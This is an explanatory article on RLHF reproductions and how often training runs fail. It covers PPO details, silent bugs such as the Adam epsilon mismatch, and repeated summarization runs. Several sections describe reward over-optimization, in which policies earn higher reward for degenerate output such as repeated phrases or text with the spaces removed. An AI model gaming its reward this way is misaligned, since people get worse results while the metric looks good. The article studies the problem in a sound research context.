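# What open reproductions of RLHF show about how often training runs fail

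## The RLHF pipeline and the ways a run can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The language model then generates new answers, the second model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The method became widely known through ChatGPT.

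Outside researchers who wanted to reproduce RLHF started from three OpenAI papers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, concentrated on Reddit posts and got summaries that people preferred to the posters' own. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT to follow instructions more generally. Labelers preferred answers from its smallest version, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI released code with the first paper and nearly 65,000 human comparisons with the second. By late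 2022, according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, outsiders had several software libraries that grew out of that code.

How often RLHF training fails matters partly because runs are expensive. The reinforcement learning for the largest Reddit model took about 320 GPU-days, and a method that failed half the time would double the cost of each successful run. The failure rate also bears on a dispute about AI safety. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that finding out whether RLHF has fundamental difficulties helps researchers decide what to work on, because more elaborate proposals for supervising AI use the same technical parts. It disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice. RLHF is relevant evidence because it is a fairly complicated plan that many groups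 have now tried.

### From example answers to a reward model

The pipeline starts with a pretrained model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), engineers train it further on example answers that people wrote. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The SFT model already gives sensible answers, so it is the natural baseline, and the two later stages are worthwhile only if reinforcement learning improves on it.

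In the second stage labelers compare answers to the same prompt. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Given an answer y_w that the labeler preferred and an answer y_l that the labeler rejected, training minimizes the average of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

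The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the labeler preferred y_w, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The loss is large when the model gives the rejected answer a clearly higher score.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. OpenAI's teams set the zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written answers averaged 0. Because the choice of zero point is arbitrary, a reward of 4 on one project's training chart can't be compared with a reward of 2 on another's.

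The reward model is also imprecise. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the labelers' choices about as accurately, or slightly less so for labelers whose choices were not in the training data. Reward model training can itself go wrong. The team used 6-billion-parameter reward models because training a 175-billion-parameter one "could be unstable".

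### Training against the reward model

In the third stage the policy, which begins as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers, receives scores and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the SFT model's probability for the same answer. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The formula is therefore usually shortened to R = r − β·KL. The coefficient β sets how strongly the KL divergence reduces the reward. At β = 0.05, a policy that has moved 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence) loses one point of reward.

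Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer, and it keeps the text close to what the reward model was trained on, since the scores are unreliable on other text. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a policy rewarded for positive sentiment without the penalty. In one sample, a romantic passage continued with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

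The reward model scores an answer only once, at the end. If a 50-token summary scores 2, we can't tell from the score which tokens helped. The value model therefore predicts the final result from each partly written answer. Training makes a token more likely when it leads to a better result than predicted, and less likely when the result is worse. Comparing results with predictions makes the updates less noisy because it removes much of the effect of a prompt being easy or hard. Stiennon and colleagues started the value model from the reward model but kept it separate from the policy because they found that updates to a shared network could partly destroy the policy early in training.

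The updates themselves follow proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for reinforcement learning in general, years before chat models. For each token PPO takes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its probability before the update, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

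where A, the advantage, is the estimate of how much better than expected the token turned out. Suppose a good token had a probability of 10% and ε is 0.2. Raising it to 12% improves the objective, and raising it further brings no extra gain. This takes away the incentive for a big jump, though it doesn't forbid one. On seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, Schulman and colleagues scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result 1. One task dragged the second figure below zero, and the networks were tiny. So the experiment shows why PPO limits its updates, and very little about how often a language model run fails.

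Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both hold the policy back. Clipping compares the policy with a very recent version of itself, while the KL penalty compares it with the SFT model it started from. Thousands of small, clipped steps can still take the policy very far from the SFT model.

### Five outcomes that people call failure

A run that trains a one-billion-parameter model to summarize forum posts, for example, can fail in at least five ways, and reports of "failed" or "unstable" training can refer to any of them.

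The simplest failure is a crash. For example, an unusually long post at step 340 might exhaust the graphics card's memory and stop the program. The program leaves an error message and an incomplete log, so nobody mistakes the crash for a result. Crashes waste time, but most come from ordinary software problems that can occur in any large training job.

Collapse is a sudden or lasting loss of useful output. In an invented example, a model's summaries look fine until step 900, but by step 950 every one reads "the the the the". KL divergence or answer length usually jumps at that point, and anyone who reads a few samples can see the problem immediately.

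Over-optimization is harder to spot because the reward keeps rising. Over two days the team's reward climbs from 1 to 5. Halfway through, readers prefer the policy's summaries to the SFT model's 65% of the time. By the end they prefer them only 30% of the time, and every summary closes with "any advice would be greatly appreciated". Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimized policy gets better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what people want. A team can therefore detect the problem only by checking the reward model against an independent judge.

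The best measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they put a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in the place of people. Its verdicts served as training data for smaller proxy reward models, PPO optimized the policy against a proxy, and the gold model scored the results. The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

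$$R_{\text{gold}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants and the starting policy scores 0. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The curve comes back down to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Taken at face value, then, there is a good deal of room between the best policy and one that is no better than the SFT model. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peak came later and the decline was gentler.

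Gao and colleagues ran almost all of these experiments without a KL penalty, and the policies still improved before they got worse. Adding the penalty had an effect similar to stopping early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no better. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings, and PPO's own limit on each update was also slowing the drift. Still, the result suggests that when a team stops training matters at least as much as its choice of β.

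How far a policy can safely move from its starting model also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data therefore extends the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3 nats. Their experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of using PPO, which needs far more KL divergence for the same gain. The exact distances therefore won't carry over to PPO runs, but the useful distance probably still grows slowly with more data.

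A silent error doesn't show up on the training charts. For example, if the code cuts the last token off every summary before the reward model scores it, the reward still rises and training ends on schedule, but the model is worse than it should have been. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, describe real errors of this kind. Many programmers use the same token to mark the end of an answer and to pad short answers to a common length. Training skips padding, so it also skips the end marker, and the model often never learns to stop. Another error is leaving on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The same text then gets different probabilities on two passes, which distorts both the KL penalty and the ratio ρ.

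At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while refactoring their code. That would usually have produced noticeable gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the KL penalty. The model kept writing fluent English while optimizing for the worst possible ratings, and soon produced only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after it had finished. That bug was obvious to anyone who read the output, but a milder one may surface only when someone checks the code line by line or compares it with an implementation known to work. Until then, researchers count the run as a success or as evidence that the method is weak.

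Last, a run can be stable without improving the model. For example, the reward might rise by 0.2 while the KL divergence stays at 3 nats, but readers choose the new summaries in only 51% of 1,000 comparisons, which is within the range of chance. Only a direct comparison with the SFT model reveals this. One cause is too little preference data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing, and that training against them gained little.

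Whether a policy is better than the SFT model depends on how it is judged. On Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues' policy scored below the supervised baseline on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, but human labelers preferred the policy 97% of the time. Neither result is conclusive, because the policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the post, and the researchers suspected that labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

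The categories also overlap. The sentiment policy that wrote "easily easily easily" had collapsed by any ordinary definition, but it was also over-optimized, because the collapse came from maximizing its reward. Two people who apply different definitions to the same logs will get different counts.

### What a useful count would measure

Over-optimization makes failures especially hard to count. If the gold-score curve is right, every run over-optimizes given enough steps, so a team that trains for a week will "fail" more often than a team that runs identical code but stops sooner. Someone who wants a usable model has a narrower concern, which is whether a competent team can reliably get a reasonable policy before over-optimization sets in. "Reasonable" has to mean better than the SFT model according to a judge other than the reward model. The team also has to recognize that policy when it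 appears, and the reward chart won't help because it shows no peak.

OpenAI's three papers don't establish how often runs fail. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. They left error bars off one set of human evaluations because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, randomness between training runs. When one policy did badly, they attributed it to that randomness. They could have checked by repeating the run, but they would have had to pay for the training and the labelers again each time.

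Public runs can fill part of the gap, because outsiders often release their logs and sometimes repeat a run with several seeds. Huang and colleagues, for example, used four seeds for each model size. How much these runs show about how often training fails depends on which ones the researchers chose to publish and which of the five outcomes they counted as failure.

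## Checking a new implementation against OpenAI's 2019 code

A programmer who suspects a silent error can run the new program alongside one that already works and look for where their numbers start to differ. In October 2023, Huang, Liu and von Werra did this for RLHF in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, some months before Huang's longer paper on summarization with other colleagues. They got the code from OpenAI's 2019 paper running again and rewrote it in PyTorch, the software library most outside researchers use. They aimed to match the original's learning curves, the charts of reward, KL divergence and similar quantities over the course of training, and did so for the two story-continuation tasks, sentiment and descriptiveness.

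### Getting the old program to run

OpenAI had written its program in an early version of TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, and by 2023 few machines could run it. The program splits a large batch of text across eight graphics cards and can't work through the batch in smaller portions on one card. Cards with 16 gigabytes of memory ran out of space, and newer cards didn't support the old TensorFlow. Running the program therefore required a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 cards, which only Amazon rented out, at $31.21 an hour.

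Some of OpenAI's data had also become corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar datasets from Hugging Face and couldn't rule out an effect on performance. The comparison also had to use a much smaller model than the one behind OpenAI's main results, which had 774 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues noted when they released their code that the public version works only with a 124-million-parameter model.

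By that measure the new program did very well, with curves nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code on both tasks. The public log of the comparison, Weights & Biases' *Regression Report*, covers about 2,000 batches with the 124-million-parameter model. Its legend has the numbers 40 and 41 beside OpenAI's code and 9 and 10 beside the new code. These look like counts of runs, but the log includes no explanation of them and no information on whether the team left any runs out. If each curve is an average over that many runs, one or two bad runs could also go unnoticed.

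A match like this shows that two programs behave alike, but both could still be wrong. OpenAI's code gives each of its eight processes a different seed for generating text but the same seed for shuffling the data. The reproduction team considered this a bug, which a faithful copy would also contain.

### Details that keep probabilities consistent

PPO and the KL penalty both compare the policy's probability for a token with an earlier model's. If the program processes the text differently in the two calculations, the comparison includes a difference that training didn't cause. Several details on the team's checklist prevent this.

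One detail to check is whether the code applies the sampling temperature when it calculates token probabilities as well as when it generates text. A language model gives each possible next token a raw number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and OpenAI used 0.7 for the style tasks. Suppose there are two possible tokens whose logits differ by 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the policy picks the one with the higher logit 81% of the time, but a calculation that skips the division gives it a probability of 73%. A program with that mistake adjusts one distribution using text sampled from another. When Huang, Liu and von Werra left out the division in an informal test, KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

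Dropout causes a similar problem if it is left on. Before the first update, the ratio ρ should be exactly 1 for every token. But if dropout makes a token's probability 10% on one pass and 13% on the next, ρ is 1.3, and PPO clips it as though the policy had changed too much. OpenAI turned dropout off in 2019, and Huang and colleagues did the same in their later summarization work.

Padding short prompts is harder to get right. The model receives a number for each token's position, and if padding is included in the count, the first real token can look like the third, which changes the model's probabilities. OpenAI's code ignores the padding and renumbers the real tokens. Hugging Face's Transformers library gives exactly the same logits as OpenAI's code if the programmer pads on the left and supplies corrected positions. However, its text-generation function already makes this correction, and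 according to a comment in the team's code, generation collapsed when they supplied the positions there too.

The two libraries also differ in when they stop generating text. OpenAI's 2019 code always samples 24 tokens, even after the model has produced an end-of-text marker, while Transformers stops at the marker by default. Passing in a new configuration to turn this off has no effect, because the loaded model's own configuration overrides it. Neither the mismatch nor the ignored setting produces an error message. In a lecture on implementing reinforcement learning for language models, Lambert calls silent implementation mistakes the hardest bugs. His first example is wrong masking (errors in which tokens the program ignores).

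### Details that control the size of updates

The remaining checklist items that affect stability concern the scale of the rewards. If a reward model's scores vary twice as much, the same β is half as strong at keeping the policy close to the starting model. OpenAI's 2019 code therefore rescales the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's text have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the raw scores had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the code would halve each score and subtract 1.5.

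During training, the code also "whitens" rewards and advantages by dividing them by their standard deviation within the batch. It shifts the average of the advantages to 0 as well. Without whitening, a batch with unusually extreme scores would produce an unusually large update. TensorFlow and PyTorch also differ here, because PyTorch's default variance divides by n − 1 and TensorFlow's divides by n. In the team's nine-number example, the smallest reward comes out as 0.05 in one library and 0.14 in the other. But over a batch of thousands of tokens, the two standard deviations differ by far less than 1%, so this discrepancy doesn't matter in training.

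OpenAI adjusted β during training to even out the differences in KL divergence between seeds. For the style tasks β starts at 0.15 and the target is 6 nats. After each batch the code applies

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL} - 6}{6},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

The clip limits the change in β to 2% per batch, so even if KL divergence jumps to 20 nats, β needs about 35 batches to double. The controller can correct a slow drift, but a sudden jump early in training will be over before the controller has much effect. Two programs that both target 6 nats will also tend to end up with similar KL curves even if they differ elsewhere, so the agreement on reward is better evidence that the implementations match than the agreement on KL.

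The write-up also contains an error that shows why running code is a better check than reading about it. Its worked example has a three-token answer with log-ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64 and a score of 0.4. It adds β times the log-ratios to the score when it should subtract them as a penalty. At β = 0.15 the total reward should be 0.36, but the printed arithmetic gives 0.44. A program with that sign error would reward the policy for drifting from its starting point, and its KL curve could hardly have matched OpenAI's, so the error is almost certainly only in the text.

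### The same epsilon in two versions of Adam

The most instructive discrepancy was in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights. A gradient tells the program in which direction, and how strongly, each weight affects the objective. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each weight: m for the gradient and v for its square. Dividing m by the square root of v gives a step of roughly the same size whether the gradients are large or small. Both averages start at zero and are too low at first, so Adam corrects them. At step t the weight θ changes by

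$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Here α is the learning rate. The decay rates β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, are unrelated to the KL coefficient β. The small constant ε, which is not PPO's clipping limit, prevents division by a number close to zero.

Kingma and Ba also gave a rearranged version that needs less computation:

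$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \hat\varepsilon}$$

To compare the two, put the definitions of the corrected averages into the first formula and multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by √(1 − β₂ᵗ). The result is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

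PyTorch and TensorFlow implement different versions of Adam, which agree only when ε̂ = ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ), where ε is PyTorch's epsilon and ε̂ is TensorFlow's. TensorFlow's documentation mentions that its epsilon is the Adam paper's "epsilon hat", but a programmer who copies the value 10⁻⁵ from one library to the other has no particular reason to look there.

At step 1 the square root is √0.001, or about 0.032, so PyTorch's effective constant is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, while TensorFlow's is 10⁻⁵ at every step.

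| Update step | √(1 − β₂ᵗ) | Effective constant in PyTorch | Constant in TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 0.309 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.795 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

OpenAI's style runs had about 7,800 updates, so most of the gap closes in the first eighth of training.

A smaller constant in the denominator means a larger step, but how much larger depends on the gradient. At step 1, a weight with a gradient of 0.1 moves by almost exactly α in both libraries, but a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁵ moves by half of α in PyTorch and by 3% of α in TensorFlow, a sixteenfold difference. The discrepancy therefore affects weights with small gradients early in the run. No single PyTorch setting removes it, because raising ε to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ would match TensorFlow at step 1 but be about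 32 times too large by the end. The team instead wrote a TensorFlow-style Adam for PyTorch.

Optimization theory does little to predict this problem. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) uses the same substitution and finds that ε doesn't affect its final convergence result. But that result concerns long-run behavior, and an RLHF policy can be damaged in its first few dozen updates.

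### What the difference did to training

To measure the effect, the team saved the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program and fed them to the new implementation. They ran it with PyTorch's Adam and with their own version of Adam, keeping everything else the same. The measurements below are from after the first two epochs (passes over the data).

| Measurement | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
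|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the initial policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio ρ | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio ρ | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam produced about 6 times the approximate KL and 4.4 times as much clipping. One token became 1.8 times as likely as before. PPO's clipping range ended at 1.2, but a large enough optimizer step can overshoot that limit.

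This is strong evidence of a cause, because the data were identical, only one component changed, and replacing it brought the numbers back almost to OpenAI's. Huang, Liu and von Werra also suspected the component might help explain the negative KL values some users of RLHF libraries were seeing, but they didn't test that.

The effect of larger early updates on a run depended on the model. GPT-2, the small model, performed about the same with both versions of Adam. With GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's version caused much larger spikes in reward and KL divergence, especially on the sentiment task. In one seed the KL divergence reached 17.5, almost three times the target. One possible explanation, which the team didn't check, is that a larger model spreads a change over more weights, so each weight gets a smaller gradient, and the two formulas differ most when gradients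 are small.

They read the spike as a sign of over-optimization. It may well have been, but a high KL divergence shows only that the policy moved far from its starting point. Nobody reported an independent judgement of that policy's text, and a spike can subside. The write-up refers to "one of the random seeds" without giving the total, so we can't calculate a failure rate even for this experiment.

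### The summarization run that went wrong

The team did not try to reproduce the summarization half of the 2019 paper because they found the training "time-consuming and brittle". The run they describe took almost four days, with the graphics cards only about 30% busy, and would have cost just under $3,000 at Amazon's price. Its reward went up, but the policy never became a "smart copier", Ziegler and colleagues' term for a model that picks out whole useful sentences from the post.

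The 2024 conference version of the audit by Huang, Liu and von Werra includes three of the outputs. For a long post about strained relations with relatives, the policy generated "We're dating now" repeatedly. The reward model scored this 2.09, which the KL penalty reduced to 1.50. On the 2019 code's scale, 2.09 is about two standard deviations above the starting model's average. The summary of a post about a video game mostly repeated "Kill them" and still scored 0.79. For a post about a card game, the policy generated one relevant sentence and then switched to a news story about a family in jail, which scored −0.48.

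The KL penalty was too weak to discourage the repetition. The first answer had a KL value of 19.45 and lost 0.59 points to it, which puts β at about 0.03. β would have had to be above 0.107 to bring that answer's total reward below zero. The team wrote that the policy "overfits somehow", but a high reward for useless text fits over-optimization better. The repetition also counts as collapse.

The failed run probably used OpenAI's code, because its log sits in the same public project as the team's runs of OpenAI's original program and it needed the same rare machine. The failure therefore doesn't show that the rewrite had a bug. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's result was fragile, because the released code couldn't repeat the published experiment. That code supported only the 124-million-parameter model, and it trained the reward model once, on comparisons of the starting model's text. For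 its best summarizers, OpenAI had kept collecting human comparisons as the policy changed, and labelers preferred the resulting Reddit summaries to those from the one-off method 71% of the time. The small model, the one-time reward training or the replacement data could have caused the failure. Huang and colleagues later got summarization to work with a new pipeline and OpenAI's second dataset.

### Five versions of PPO on Atari games

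Nobody had made a large enough comparison for language models to show whether versions of the same algorithm normally differ this much, but there is a good one for video games. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested PPO from five well-known libraries on 56 Atari games, using the same settings for each library. They trained five agents per game with each library, for 280 trials per library and 1,400 in all. The study took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

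For each trial, Hundal and colleagues averaged the agent's reward over its last 100 episodes and put it on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional human tester scores 1. Half of the trials with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's own Baselines ended above the human score, compared with fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading code example, so anyone who followed the library's instructions could have had the same trouble. The cause in RLlib remained unknown, and Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have configured it wrongly.

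The three good libraries still differed from one another in nine games. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two around 0.9 million. Baselines allowed longer episodes by default, and when the researchers set the same limit for all three libraries, its score fell to about 0.85 million. Episode limits explained the differences in three of the nine games. The libraries also limited and averaged gradients differently, which looked just as suspicious in the code, but removing those differences changed nothing. The cause in the other six games remained unknown, though library developers suggested two more possibilities. Some of the six differences may be due to chance, since with 56 games and a 5% significance threshold, about three should differ by chance. The difference in Chopper Command isn't due to chance, since two libraries scored more than 5,500 there and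 Baselines about 900.

These percentages don't carry over to RLHF, because Atari agents start from random networks and get their reward from the game. The study is still useful here because the researchers chose the games, the settings and the number of trials, and then counted how many trials passed a fixed threshold, which gives a frequency. That frequency depends on the choice of games. All five libraries failed at Montezuma's Revenge, so a list with more games like it would have lowered every percentage.

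The RLHF audit looked for discrepancies and followed up the one with the largest consequences. This is a good way to find a cause of instability, but it doesn't show how common the instability is. Estimating how often the Adam problem makes runs fail would require knowing how many outside projects used PyTorch's version of Adam with a similar epsilon, how many of those trained models large enough to be affected, and how often an early spike left the final policy worse than the SFT model. A project could also have the Adam problem but fail for an unrelated reason, such as its handling of padding.

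The Atari results also give a reason not to pool runs from different libraries. Across all five libraries, between 30% and 36% of trials were superhuman, which does not match the share for any single library.

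## Repeating OpenAI's summarization experiment

After the summarization run on the 2019 code ended in repetition, Huang tried the task again with a different group, this time reproducing OpenAI's better-documented 2020 paper on Reddit summaries. OpenAI had released the human comparisons, a finished 1.3-billion-parameter policy and the code to run it, so the group could compare its own summaries with those of a model known to work. In March 2024, Huang and colleagues published a new pipeline, twelve trained policies with their logs, and an account of two policies that went wrong.

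They picked summarization partly because it is easy to judge. A bad summary usually gets a fact wrong, leaves out the main point or makes something up, and a reader can check that in a minute. Judging 800 lines of code from a chat model takes far longer. Short answers also make training faster, so the group could iterate quickly until the pipeline worked. The twelve published runs came after this process, and the count excludes any runs that failed along the way.

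### Twelve policies and one learning rate

The group used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. At each size, they trained an SFT model, a reward model and a policy with each of four random seeds. They trained the SFT models on 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and the reward models on 92,858 human comparisons. PPO then ran for one million episodes, each consisting of one summary that the policy writes and the reward model scores, so the policy went through the posts about eight and a half times. With 512 summaries in a batch and four passes over each batch, it received about 7,800 updates.

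Most settings came from OpenAI's paper, including the penalty coefficient β = 0.05. The new pipeline kept β fixed, whereas the 2019 code used a controller that raised it when a policy drifted too far.

The main difference from OpenAI's setup was the learning rate. OpenAI searched for good learning rates separately for each stage. For the supervised models, it tried at least seven values per size and settled on 6.35 × 10⁻⁵ for its 1.3B model and 2.83 × 10⁻⁵ for its 6.7B one. Huang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three stages at all three sizes, without a search.

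This makes the twelve runs unusually good evidence about failure. A team that tries seven learning rates and publishes only the best result leaves out six others, some of which may have been collapses. Here all twelve runs used the same settings, and the group published all four seeds at each size, "including failure cases for analysis". However, a failure at one size might only mean that the shared learning rate suits that size badly. OpenAI's supervised models needed higher rates at smaller sizes, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ is about a twentieth of the rate used for its 1.3B supervised model, so it doesn't look too high for a 1B model. But the right rate for supervised training is weak evidence of the right rate for PPO.

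### What to do with an unfinished summary

A summary gets no valid score if the policy runs out of space before writing the end-of-text marker. The reward model reads the whole summary but is trained to give a meaningful score only at that marker. It also outputs a number at every other position, but training never corrects those numbers. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a summary scores 0.65 at the marker, while the numbers printed for the words before it are nearly all negative and go as low as −7.04.

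The group noticed that OpenAI's released policy always finished within its limit of 48 tokens, and inferred how OpenAI had probably achieved this. In their version, the policy always generates 53 tokens, which is about as much text in Pythia's vocabulary as 48 tokens in OpenAI's. The program then cuts the text at the first end marker, replaces everything after it with padding and passes the result to the reward model. If there is no marker, the program assigns a score of −1 instead of the reward model's score.

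The rule gives every summary a defined score, but it discourages the policy from rambling only if −1 is worse than what finished summaries usually score. The group set the reward model's zero point at the average for human-written summaries, and an SFT model can start well below that. In two printed examples, a 6.9B reward model gave a 1B SFT model's summaries −3.4 and −4.0. A policy that typically scored −3.4 would gain 2.4 points by not finishing. There is no sign that this happened here, and the trained policies did learn to end their summaries. But on a task with lower starting scores, the same rule could teach a model never to stop.

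The version in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training, avoids that problem. According to the library's documentation, *PPO Trainer*, it subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of an unfinished answer instead of replacing the score. It therefore has to rely on a score from a position where the reward model wasn't trained to give one, although such scores tend to be low anyway.

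Neither version does anything about a policy that writes nonsense and finishes on time.

### The larger models

Huang and colleagues evaluated the final policies by giving GPT-3.5 a post and two summaries in random order, one from the policy and one by a human, and asking which was better. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B policy's summary nearly 80% of the time. Preference rates rose with model size, as they had in OpenAI's experiment. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies did better than OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

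The 80% figure is for the best of four seeds, so a typical 6.9B run did somewhat worse. It also isn't directly comparable with the results in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, because people compared the summaries there and GPT-3.5 compared them here. GPT-3.5 may have overrated long summaries. The policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT models did, and their win rate rose with length. But when the group compared summaries of similar length, the policies still beat the SFT models at every length.

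Summary length also explains why reward whitening appeared to damage training in a side experiment. Whitening, which OpenAI used in 2019, rescales the rewards within each batch. When the group added it, the policies' win rates fell, but their summaries also became shorter. At equal lengths, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well.

### Two policies that earned more for worse summaries

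Two of the four 1B policies went wrong. Their KL divergences ended at around 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One of the two had stopped putting spaces between words and ended a summary about a friend on social media with "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated".

These two runs did better on the training objective than the others, reaching a higher total reward even after the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a KL divergence of 85 is 4.25 points. If an ordinary run ended at a KL divergence of 20, say, its penalty would be only 1 point, so the reward model would have had to score the drifting policy's run-together text more than 3.25 points higher for that policy to have the higher total. Hugging Face's documentation advises users that total reward should keep going up if training works as intended. That check is useful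 for catching a run that learns nothing, but these two runs would have passed it.

The number of failures among the twelve runs therefore depends on the definition. All twelve raised the objective, so none failed by that measure. If a failure is a policy whose summaries an independent judge rates far below the human ones, two of the twelve failed, both among the four runs at the smallest size. Huang and colleagues identify no failures among the eight larger runs, but they didn't set a threshold in advance, and the 20% describes what they saw. A stricter standard, such as beating the SFT model with the same seed by a clear margin, might add to the count. With so few runs, any of these rates could change a lot by chance.

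Both failures are clear cases of over-optimization, but whether they also count as collapse is a matter of judgment. The summary with no spaces is useless in practice, but a patient reader can still work out what the post was about, which is impossible with "easily easily easily".

The evaluation also covered only the final version of each policy. If the gold-score curve from Gao and colleagues applies here, both runs probably produced better summaries than the SFT model at some point, but training continued past that point because the schedule called for a million episodes. A team that had checked samples every hour might have stopped in time and reported two successes.

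### How much the small reward model explains

Both failures happened at the 1B model size, where the reward models were also weakest. Huang and colleagues tested all the reward models on human comparisons not used in training and measured how often the models agreed with GPT-3.5's choices.

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |
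| Standard deviation of scores | 1.66 | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Policies reported as over-optimized | 2 of 4 | none | none |

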